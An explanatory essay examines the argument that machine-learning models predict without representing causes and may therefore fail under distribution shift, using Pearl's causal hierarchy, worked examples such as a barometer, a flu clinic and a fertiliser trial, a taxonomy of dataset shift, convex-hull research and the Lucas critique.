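# Prediction without causal understanding: why AI models can fail in novel situations, and what that does to risk

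## The argument and the terms it is made in

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples. Engineers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want (photographs with the names of the objects in them, scans with diagnoses, passages of text with the next word), and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs closely match those in the examples. The finished function is called the model. Such models filter email, read scans and help steer cars. Large language models are first trained to predict the next word of a text, and now also work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

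Critics have long argued that an AI model can predict well without containing any information about what causes what. This omission does no harm as long as conditions stay as they were when the engineers gathered their training examples. When conditions change, the relationship behind the predictions may no longer hold, and the model may keep giving confident answers that are wrong. Critics conclude that relying on these models makes risk events more likely. A risk event is any occurrence that causes harm, such as a crash, a missed diagnosis or a market run.

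Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Training selects a mapping that makes the average error on the training data small.
2. A mapping with a small average error need not represent the causes of what it predicts.
3. Where the causes or the circumstances change, such a mapping can fail.
4. Systems in use meet such changes, and the opacity of the models hides the fault beforehand.

Therefore the use of such systems makes harmful events more likely.

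Premise 1 is close to a plain description of training. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what is possible ("need not", "can"), so they alone don't establish the conclusion, which is a comparison ("more likely"). The conclusion also requires a figure for how often the changed situations come up, and something to compare the model with. For example, a model that replaces tired human readers and makes far fewer mistakes on ordinary scans can lower the total number of missed diagnoses, even if it does badly on scans from a new machine.

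### Learning from examples

In supervised learning the training data are pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$, and the aim is a function $f$ that gives the right $y$ for a new $x$. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out the standard theory. It assumes that every pair comes independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution $p(x, y)$, the training distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this assumption to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. A loss function $c$ puts a number on each mistake, for instance 0 for the right class and 1 for the wrong one. The engineer would like to minimise the risk, which is the average loss over everything the distribution can produce:

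$$R[f] = \int c(y, f(x)) \, dp(x, y)$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $p$. The training procedure therefore minimises the average loss on the examples in hand, the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}[f] = \frac{c(y_1, f(x_1)) + c(y_2, f(x_2)) + \dots + c(y_m, f(x_m))}{m}$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. In a neural network, $f$ has many adjustable parameters (often billions), and training repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the sum. The first stage of training a language model has the same form. There $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to $y$.

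Neither formula has a term for why $y$ goes with $x$. Any regularity that lowers the sum will do.

A low error on the examples would be worthless if the function had merely memorised them. Learning theory limits that danger. One classic result is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function in the chosen class satisfies

$$R[f] - \hat{R}[f] \le \sqrt{\frac{h + h\log(2m/h) + \log(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

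Here $h$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so for them $h = 3$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is then about 0.058, so with 95% confidence the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most about 5.8 percentage points. For large neural networks $h$ is usually so big that the bound is useless, and engineers rely on a held-out test instead. They train on part of the data and measure the error on the rest.

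Two projects from the 1970s show how this works. The statistician Leo Breiman consulted on both and describes them in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). In one, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to determine whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a cheap measurement of the weights of its fragments. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, built a decision tree on 25,000 of them, and got 95% accuracy on the other 5,000. With a test of that size, the margin of error is about 0.6 of a percentage point either way. The method is attractive because the test would be just as precise for any other function with that accuracy, however the function worked inside.

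But the guarantee holds only if the test cases are new to the model. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, recount how OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair problems, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The test also measures average performance, so an engineer learns little from it about rare cases. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 5,000. Above all, future cases have to come from the same distribution as the test cases. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that the guarantee no longer holds when they don't, and give the example of a vision system that recognises cows reliably but may miss a cow standing on a beach.

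Breiman's other project shows how a test can miss a change of this sort. The agency wanted to predict Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead. Cars were the main source of ozone, but commuting varied by only a few per cent from one weekday to the next, so the day's ozone depended on the weather and a model could leave out traffic without losing accuracy. Breiman's team used more than 450 weather variables, with five years of data for training and two for testing. The project failed for an ordinary reason, too many false alarms. But suppose the model had passed its test, and the city had used the forecasts to keep half the cars at home on bad days. The same weather would then have produced less ozone, and nothing in the model's inputs would have reflected the change.

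### Three levels of causal question

The ozone case depends on the difference between observing that a variable has a certain value and setting it to that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, uses this difference to sort questions into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the levels as follows.

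*Association* is about what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. We write this kind of relationship as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where we observe $x$. In this example, we can estimate it from sales records alone.

*Intervention* concerns what happens if we act, such as what sales will be if we double the price. It is written $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside. We can't predict the result from past sales at the higher price alone, because whatever led the shop to charge more then may also have affected sales.

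*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, suppose Joe spent two years at college and we know his salary. What would he earn if he had finished his degree? The expression $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ is the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that we actually observed $X = x'$ and $Y = y'$.

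Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Experiments and assumptions about what affects what both give information about interventions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named the three levels the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, and the rule now has an exact form as a theorem.

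A causal model describes which variables affect which, and how, and so determines what would happen if one of them were changed. In the usual version, each variable has an equation, $X_i := f_i(\text{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\text{PA}_i$ are its direct causes and $U_i$ stands for everything else that influences it. To work out the effect of an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. If the model is drawn with arrows from causes to effects, this removes the arrows that lead into the variable. $X$ has a causal effect on $Y$ if at least two settings of $X$ lead to different distributions of $Y$.

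Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the difference with invented data on two genes whose activity is equally and strongly correlated with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B is correlated with it only because a third factor drives both. Knocking out gene A therefore diminishes the trait, but knocking out gene B has no effect on it. A biologist could not predict which result to expect from the correlations alone.

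The definition in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes premise 2 testable. Under this definition, a model tracks causes only if it represents dependencies of the form $P(p \mid do(X = x))$, so its predictions remain stable under interventions. The definition does not depend on whether people can interpret the model or whether its explanations sound right.

### The barometer

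A very small case shows the whole difficulty. Let $X = 1$ mean that a barometer's needle is low and $Y = 1$ that a storm follows. The records show

$$P(X=1) = 0.5, \quad P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.9, \quad P(Y=1 \mid X=0) = 0.1.$$

In 100 typical days, the needle is low on 50, and a storm follows on 45 of those. It is high on the other 50, and calm weather follows on 45 of those. The mapping with the smallest average error forecasts a storm when the needle is low and calm weather when it is high. It is right on 90% of days, both in the training data and in any held-out test.

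In one causal model, the needle causes the storm, $X \to Y$. In another, the storm is already building and moves the needle, $Y \to X$; storms occur on half of all days, and the needle registers the coming weather correctly nine times in ten. Both models imply the same 45, 5, 5 and 45 days, so even a million more days of records would not show which one is right. But they imply different answers to questions about anything other than observation.

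| Level | Question | Expression | If $X \to Y$ | If $Y \to X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The needle is low. How likely is a storm? | $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Intervention | Someone pushes the needle down. How likely is a storm? | $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | The needle was low and a storm came. How likely is it that the storm would have come with the needle high? | $P(Y_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, Y=1)$ | between 0 and 0.11 | 1 |

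Under $Y \to X$, pushing the needle breaks its dependence on the weather, so the chance of a storm returns to its usual value of 0.5. $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is not identifiable from the records, meaning that the available data and assumptions don't determine it uniquely.

Experiments have limits too, which is why the bottom row gives a range. Suppose $X \to Y$ is true and someone has measured both 0.9 and 0.1 by moving the needle many times. At least two explanations would produce the same results in every experiment. In the first, a storm comes on 10% of days wherever the needle is set, no storm comes on another 10% wherever it is set, and on the remaining 80% the needle's position determines whether one comes. A storm that followed a low needle then had a one-in-nine chance of coming anyway. In the second, the needle works backwards on 10% of days and normally on the rest, so a storm that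 followed a low needle would never have come with the needle high.

The argument about risk depends on the middle row. Suppose a child plays with the barometer, so that each morning the needle sits high or low at random. If $X \to Y$ holds, the forecasts are still right on 90% of days. If $Y \to X$ holds, accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, and the share of storms that arrive without a warning rises from one in ten to one in two. The needle is still low on half of all days, so a check for unusual readings would miss the change in the mechanism, the process that produces the needle's position.

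Real barometers fit neither picture, since falling air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Say that pressure, $Z$, is low on half of all days, and that the needle and the storm each match it on 94.7% of days, with separate and unrelated errors. They then agree with each other on 90% of days, and the records of $X$ and $Y$ look the same as ever. Someone who also has records of $Z$, and knows which way the arrows point, can work out the effect of moving the needle without touching it. The formula is one that Pearl uses to introduce the subject:

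$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z) \, P(z)$$

The calculation gives $0.5 \times 0.947 + 0.5 \times 0.053 = 0.5$. It uses only observations and the assumptions that storms don't move needles directly and that pressure is the only thing that affects both. Those assumptions come from knowledge of barometers, and the data cannot confirm them.

The wording of premise 2 is disputed. Writers on causality often claim that statistical methods cannot answer questions about interventions. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that Bayesian networks, a standard statistical tool, can answer them, including when an intervention shifts the distribution. The two positions do not really conflict on the barometer example. A probabilistic model that includes the right assumptions gives 0.5, while a fit to the records of $X$ and $Y$ without them gives 0.9 or no answer.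 Premise 2 is therefore defensible as a claim about what the training data and training objective leave undetermined, not as a claim about probability theory.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Premise 4 concerns opacity, which the literature often describes with the term "black box", used in several senses. Breiman applied it to nature, which turns inputs into outcomes by a process the statistician cannot see. Pearl, in a footnote, lists "black-box" among the names for reasoning at the level of association. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019), the machine-learning practitioner Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith use it to mean that engineers cannot tell why a network produced a given output, a complaint they raise about liability disputes. This last usage is the most common, and the useful definition is close to it. A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but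 whose way of reaching them its users cannot read.

On that definition, being a black box and lacking a causal model are separate properties. A regression of national birth rates on the number of breeding storks has one slope and one intercept, so anybody can read it, but it gives no sound basis for predicting what would happen to births if a government imported storks. The equations in a large physics simulator of the atmosphere do describe mechanisms, so a meteorologist can raise the simulated sea temperature and compute the consequences. But the simulator has millions of interacting quantities, and nobody can trace by eye why it produces rain on a particular day.

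A readable model may even mislead. Breiman considered choosing the best five of 30 predictors for a linear regression, which allows about 140,000 combinations. Many of them typically come within 1% of the lowest error, and he wrote out three such equations that had almost no variables in common. All three are readable, but they imply different things about which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He warned that the conclusions drawn from a fitted model "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism."

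Breiman's paper divides statisticians into two cultures. The first, which he put at 98% of the profession, assumes a particular form for the process that generated the data and estimates its parameters. The second treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well. Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, concluded on rereading the paper that both cultures describe data, but only the first does so in a form that people can interpret. He had at first read the division roughly as one between causal and merely predictive modelling, as readers often do. He also defended uninterpretable methods, writing that once an analyst has used a causal model to decide what to estimate, they can safely leave the prediction to an algorithm that nobody can read.

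Opacity matters less to the argument than the phrase "black box" suggests. It does not cause the failure, since the barometer rule, "low needle, therefore storm", is only one line long and still fails. Opacity removes one chance to catch the fault in advance, which is to read the model and notice the weakness. But even with a readable model, the reader has to know something about the world that the model leaves out. In the barometer's case, they have to know what moves the needle.

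### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Breiman gave the debate much of its vocabulary, but he sided with prediction. He complained that statisticians assumed convenient equations and then believed them. He noted that the theory of algorithmic modelling makes one assumption, i.i.d. data, but didn't pursue what happens without it. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, found his division between data and algorithmic modelling "far more ephemeral" twenty years later, largely because data modellers had adopted algorithmic methods themselves.

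Some critics claim that current models often fail in new situations, while others claim that any system that learns statistically must fail in them. This difference matters because the two claims need different evidence. Repeated failures support the first claim but cannot establish the second, which a single clear success could refute. A new model that handles new situations well weakens the first claim for that model.

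The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the first claim in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, where he argues that current machine learning is bad at outliers, cases far from the training examples. His example is a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. He quotes the engineer Phil Koopman, who attributed the crash to the system having no training pictures of such a thing. A person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus traces the problem to experiments he ran in the 1990s on small three-layer networks, which could handle cases slightly beyond their examples but failed badly on cases further away. He favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules such as "don't run into big things", so he does not think machines in general have this defect.

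His case also differs slightly from the barometer's. The car met an input that its training had not covered, but the causes of collisions on that road had not changed. Premise 3 covers both problems with the words "causes or circumstances", though a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, more pictures of overturned trailers would have helped that car, but the forecaster's problem would remain even with more records of needles and storms.

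Mary Cummings, an engineer who works on automation and safety, argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that deep learning can detect patterns but lacks "any sense of causality", which a system needs to handle a novel situation. For example, a driver can infer where a lane runs when snow covers half its markings, but a vision system depends on edges that the snow has hidden. Engineers usually reply that they need more examples. Cummings doubts that they can ever gather enough, because each new sensor and each new condition requires more data. She limits her claim to AI "in current formulations" and to the foreseeable future, so it is a claim about AI as of 2021 that later systems could prove wrong.

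The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg go further in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), which contrasts AI's data-based prediction with people's theory-based causal reasoning. People can believe something that the data don't yet support and run experiments to produce new data. Their main example is powered flight. A later column that builds on their work, Communications of the ACM's *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, concludes more strongly that AI is "necessarily" backward-looking, since its outputs are a function of past data, and that it has no mechanism for predictions well beyond those data. But a function fitted to past data can make such predictions if it matches the underlying mechanism. Newton's law of gravitation was also fitted to past observations, and it gives the paths of spacecraft that nobody had yet built. Whether AI models' functions match the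 mechanism is the question in dispute. The column's evidence is also dated. It cites the ARC puzzles, small visual problems meant to be new to every solver, as a test on which people far outperformed any algorithm. Scores on the original puzzles have since risen sharply, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, has followed.

The best-known claim that causal models are necessary is in Pearl's 2018 paper. Pearl wrote that robustness to a changed environment "requires a causal model of the environment" and can't be achieved at the level of association, because associations don't reveal which mechanisms a change has affected. This applies to any system that only optimises some property of the observed data, whichever property that is. Five years later he took part of this back. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still confined to level one, association.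 Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A chatbot can therefore repeat causal knowledge from its training text. With some prompting, ChatGPT had solved his puzzle about a firing squad, in which the prisoner dies even if one soldier holds fire. Pearl still denied that it had a causal model of its own, and predicted that it would need fresh prompting for a problem with the same structure about, say, inoculation. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results, at "level one and three-fourths".

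Researchers disagree about how much this concession weakens the argument. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, hold that models such as GPT-4 have disproved Pearl's critique of AI, though not the value of his causal models. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, restates the strong claim without the concession. He argues that any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", and he includes virtually all current language models in this class. The mathematics behind this claim applies to data that record only the variables themselves, like the barometer's log. It does not cover a log that also notes that the child moved the needle without affecting the storms, and written text is full of such notes. Fokoué accepts that regularities in the training data can produce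 apparent causal reasoning, but he declines to call the result understanding.

Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping version of the argument in a 2019 paper that contains nearly every premise on the list. They argue that statistical models need a stable environment, that a model given data unlike its training distribution will fail and "will not alert the user", that networks cannot tell correlation from causation, and that nobody can see why networks produce the outputs they do. They concluded that machine learning alone was out of the question for driving cars or running intensive care units. They still made an exception for cases where the training text itself spells out the causal relation. Pearl made a similar concession four years later.

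By 2026 Landgrebe and Smith had come to argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, a thesis they describe as "modal and universal". Their argument rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one case for long enough gives the same averages as watching many cases at once. A simple bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance is not ergodic, because average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, while almost every player loses about 5% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are also non-ergodic, so the situations a system meets in use will always follow a different distribution from its training data, and a low training error does not guarantee a low error in use. They concede that the failures of particular benchmarks do not prove the thesis, and that models continue to make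 measurable progress on tests built to resist contamination.

Their argument shows that the guarantee no longer holds, but not that the model fails. Suppose that, in the barometer world where the needle causes the storm, someone holds the needle low on eight days out of ten. Storms become far more frequent and the distribution no longer resembles the training data, but the old rule is still right on nine days in ten.

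## What makes a situation novel for a model

So whether a change does harm depends on which part of the distribution it alters. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used the same name for different kinds of change and different names for the same kind. Their definitions depend on whether the inputs cause the outcome ($X \to Y$) or the outcome causes the inputs ($Y \to X$). The table uses those definitions and adds two further cases, new variables and inputs outside the support of the training distribution. $P_{tr}$ is the distribution in training and $P_{use}$ is the distribution in use.

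| Change | In symbols | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Input frequencies (covariate shift) | $P(x)$ changes, $P(y \mid x)$ does not | A model that estimates temperature from altitude moves to a hillier country |
| Outcome frequencies (label shift) | $P(y)$ changes, $P(x \mid y)$ does not | Flu is rarer in summer but has the same symptoms |
| Mechanism (concept shift) | $P(y \mid x)$ changes if $X \to Y$; $P(x \mid y)$ changes if $Y \to X$ | A country starts driving on the other side of the road |
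| Inputs outside the support | $P_{use}(x) > 0$ where $P_{tr}(x) = 0$ | A farmer uses eight times more fertiliser than anyone has tested |
| Selection of cases | $P_{tr}(x, y) = P(x, y \mid s = 1)$, where $s = 1$ marks the recorded cases | A bank learns who repays only among people it lent to |
| A new variable | $y$ depends on $x$ and $z$, but $z$ never varied in training | Delivery apps arrive, and a restaurant still forecasts its trade from the weather |

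### When only the frequencies change

Covariate shift leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged, so a purely associational model can still predict well. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different shares of stations at each altitude, but the temperature at a given altitude is much the same in both because the same physics produces it. A curve fitted to the Austrian stations will work in Switzerland even if the people using it haven't thought about causes.

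A model's average accuracy can fall simply because hard cases become more common. Suppose a model classifies 99% of sharp photographs correctly and 70% of blurred ones. If blurred photographs go from a tenth of the total to half, the model's average accuracy drops from 96.1% to 84.5%. If 70% is the best possible accuracy on blurred photographs, a causal model would lose just as much.

A model that is too simple to fit every input will best fit the inputs most common in training. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each training example by $P_{use}(x)/P_{tr}(x)$. If mountain stations make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the stations in use, each one gets a weight of five. Weighting doesn't help if the training data contain no mountain stations.

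Label shift is a bigger problem for an associational model. Suppose half the patients at a winter clinic have flu, and 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of the others. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu is then $0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89$. In July only 2% of patients have flu, and the same calculation gives 0.14, but a model fitted in winter still gives 0.89. A causal model stores the rate of flu separately from the way flu produces fever, so a doctor only has to update that rate and apply Bayes' rule to get the new answer.

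The doctor may be able to find the July flu rate without diagnosing anyone. The share of patients with a fever falls from 45% in winter to 11.4% in July, and solving $0.8\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.114$ gives a flu rate $\pi$ of 2%. But this works only because the doctor knows that flu causes fever. Someone who assumed covariate shift would keep the winter probabilities of flu, 0.89 with a fever and 0.18 without, and get a rate of 26%. The July temperature charts fit both answers. Tasche (2023) calls the general problem ill-posed for this reason, and notes that people usually settle it by considering what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, similarly describe adapting to such shifts as containing "a hidden causal discovery problem".

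Not all papers define label shift correctly, so the definition is worth checking. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in $P(y)$ with $P(y \mid x)$ fixed, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same mistake in their closing summary. When $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed, $P(y)$ can change only if $P(x)$ does. That is covariate shift, under which the winter model would still be right in July.

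### When the mechanism changes

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Pedestrians had learned to look right first before stepping off the kerb, but the nearest cars now came from the left. The streets, cars and crossings looked as they had the day before, so nothing in the scene was novel in the ordinary sense, but the association pedestrians had learned was now reversed.

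A correct causal model of the old traffic would also have been wrong that morning, because one of its equations described a rule no longer in force. It would have had an advantage over a purely associational model only once somebody reported the change. A person who knows why cars come from where they do can replace "keep left" with "keep right" and work out where to look, on which side to overtake and where buses will need their doors. A purely associational model needs new examples for each of these. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If they are right, a causal model can usually be corrected by changing only a few of its parts.

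Most changes of this kind happen without warning. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks* describes a traffic-light controller whose inputs are the numbers of vehicles in each lane. When drivers' habits change, a queue like thousands the controller has handled before may develop quite differently over the next few minutes. A causal model would handle this only if it included the cause of the change in habits and someone measured that cause.

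### Outside the range of the data

Causal knowledge gives no general protection here. Suppose an agricultural station runs randomised trials of a fertiliser at doses $x$ from 0 to 50 kg per hectare, and the true yield in tonnes per hectare is

$$y = 2 + 0.04x - 0.0001x^2.$$

Over the tested doses this curve is almost straight, and the line $y = 2 + 0.035x$ stays within 0.07 tonnes of it. At 400 kg the line predicts 16 tonnes, but the field yields 2, the same as with no fertiliser. The station knew that fertiliser affects yield and had measured the effect by experiment, yet its forecast is eight times the actual yield. A causal model with the right equation at every dose would predict the yield correctly, but the trials could not have identified that equation.

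Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that training data determine $P(y \mid x)$ only on their support, the range of inputs they cover. Outside it, any value fits the data equally well, so there is no answer to whether the mechanism has changed there, and standard measures of concept shift can take any value. Chen and Xia's alternative pairs new inputs mainly with nearby training inputs and compares the outcomes. This gives an upper limit on the model's error in the new conditions, which grows with the distance the inputs have moved and with how steeply the model's predictions can change. Calculating this limit requires labelled cases from the new conditions, which an engineer may not have before something goes wrong.

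Estimates of treatment effects have the same limit. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen list overlap as one of the conditions for making them, meaning that every kind of patient must have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If doctors have never given a drug to people with kidney disease, its effect on them remains unknown even with a complete diagram of causes.

Extrapolation therefore depends on assumptions about the shape of the function. *Into the danger zone* (2026) works out how far stable extrapolation can go for functions of many variables. If the function becomes smoother in each successive variable, extrapolation stays stable further out in the smoother directions, which the paper calls a "blessing of high dimensionality". A simple function does not always extrapolate well. Newton's law is simple and holds far beyond the observations behind it, but the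 fertiliser line is also simple and does not hold beyond its data.

A situation inside the support can also be novel for a model if the training data contain few or no examples of it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support, but notes that estimation is already difficult wherever data are sparse. For example, a flood higher than any in fifty years of river records may always have had a small positive probability, which would put it inside the support, but a model trained on those records has no example of it.

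*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a constant, often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. This counts against critics' usual expectation that a neural network will give wild and confident answers far from its training data. But a constant prediction is safe only where an average answer is safe. During a record flood, a forecast of the average river level would be dangerous.

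### Missing cases and missing variables

Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat selection as a cause of the other shifts, and the type of shift depends on how the cases were chosen. Records lost purely at random cause no shift. If a bank chose borrowers by recorded income alone, its data differ from the data on all applicants by a covariate shift. An associational model can still predict well at income levels where the bank approved at least some people.

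A model's predictions can be seriously wrong when its training data covers only cases that people selected using information nobody recorded. Suppose 100 people with low incomes apply for loans. Loan officers approve the 20 who impress them at interview, and 18 of those repay. Of the 80 they reject, 42 would have repaid. A model trained only on incomes and repayments will predict a 90% repayment rate for people with low incomes. If the bank then replaces the officers with the model, it will lend to all 100 applicants, and 60 will repay.

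A causal model that included the interview would not produce the 60% figure either, because no record contains it. It would show that approved applicants are an unrepresentative sample, so the bank would know to lend to a few people at random first or use a statistical correction. The best-known correction, by the economist James Heckman, assumes particular equations for selection and outcome, and often works well only with good data on what affected selection but not the outcome.

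When a situation involves a new variable, even the list of things to measure is out of date. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls prediction in a direction in which the existing data never varied "hyperpolation". It is sometimes possible. For example, a lamp near a wall casts a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge, and someone who recognises the hyperbola as a slice through a cone can predict where the light falls in the rest of the room. Ord suggests that this works when the whole is simpler than the slice, but stresses that infinitely many other wholes would fit. He adds that the missing variable must have been constant in the old data. Otherwise, it may have caused effects that the model attributes to something else.

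When delivery apps appear, the restaurant's associational model keeps predicting as if they did not exist, and a causal model with no variable for them cannot calculate their effect. Richens and Everitt's theory represents change as intervention, and they note that new variables and selection bias do not naturally fit this description. The causal model is still easier to extend. An owner who knows that rain keeps customers at home, and that apps reach people at home, can add one arrow to the causal diagram and keep the rest.

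### New combinations and the convex hull

One way to define "novel" exactly is to use geometry. The convex hull of a set of data points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two points in the region. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation, though Ord uses "extrapolation" only for directions in which the data did vary. Many people assume that models are reliable inside the hull and unreliable outside it.

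*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with high-dimensional data, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ training points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

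They found the same pattern in the features that a trained network computes from photographs. The network turned each ImageNet photograph into 512 numbers, and they picked some of these at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training set. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Networks classify such photographs well, so lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

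Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it describes the wrong space. A point halfway along an arc, for example, lies between the two ends but not on the straight line joining them. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in the last layer before the answer to eight, or sometimes four, while keeping the original accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found a related pattern in the raw pixels, where test photographs lay outside the hull but far closer to it than images with shuffled pixels did.

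Researchers still dispute whether networks interpolate, and Bonnasse-Gahot's evidence comes from simple networks on two fairly easy datasets. The two sides mostly agree on the point that matters for risk. Bonnasse-Gahot also found no obvious link between accuracy and the share of test images inside the hull, but closeness to particular training images was associated with accuracy.

A case can also be inside the hull and still be unlike the training data. Suppose a dosing model is trained only on children under ten and adults over seventy. A forty-year-old patient is inside the hull, but the training data include no one of a similar age. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on exposure to mixtures of pesticides, also warns that regions inside the hull may contain little or no data.

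New combinations of familiar parts are the most common hard case. If each input is a list of yes-or-no features, the possible inputs are the corners of a cube in many dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues point out that every corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, so any unseen combination is an extrapolation if that means falling outside the hull of the training data. Whether a new combination causes trouble depends on how its parts act together. Suppose 5% of untreated patients have a certain symptom, compared with 7% of those on drug A and 8% of those on drug B. If the effects add up, 10% of patients on both drugs will have it. If each drug slows the body's removal of the other, the figure could be 40%. Both forecasts are consistent with the records of patients on one drug or none, and with a causal diagram that has an arrow from each drug to the symptom. A pharmacologist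 who knows how the body clears the drugs can choose between the forecasts.

For judging risk, a situation is novel when the training data and any true assumptions built into the model do not determine the right answer. Most new photographs of cats are not novel in this sense, although nearly all of them lie outside the convex hull of the training data. The Swedish street was familiar to every pedestrian but became novel on the morning when traffic switched from the left side of the road to the right.

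### Changes caused by using the model

People act on predictions, and their actions can change what the model was predicting. A navigation app can send so many drivers down a quick side road that it becomes slow. A spam filter blocks certain phrases, so spammers rewrite their messages until they get through. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that an opponent like the spammer can introduce any kind of shift. They considered shifts in which the input frequencies and the mechanism change together impossible to solve with the methods available in 2012.

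The classic analysis comes from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that governments could not compare policies by using models fitted to past data, because the behaviour in those data depended partly on the policies people expected at the time. A small example shows how this works. Let $\pi$ now be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation people expect, and $u$ unemployment, all in per cent, and suppose that

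$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e).$$

Only surprise inflation reduces unemployment. Under the old policy, the central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses at random by up to two points, so everyone expects 2%, and the records of unemployment $u$ and inflation $\pi$ follow the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ exactly. A minister notices that years with 4% inflation have 4% unemployment and orders 4% inflation every year. In the first year, nobody expects it and unemployment falls to 4%. After that, people expect 4% inflation, so it no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation at twice the old target.

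Inflation of 4% was within the range of the data, and inflation really did affect unemployment, so the minister did not confuse correlation with causation. Because the bank's misses were random, the records were as good as an experiment, and they correctly give the effect of a single surprise year, $do(\pi = 4)$. But the minister changed the policy rule, which also changes what people expect. A causal model can account for this only if it has an arrow from the policy rule to expectations.

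Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. How much his critique matters depends on how far expectations move. If they rose only from 2% to 2.5%, unemployment would settle at 4.25%, and the minister's forecast would be nearly right.

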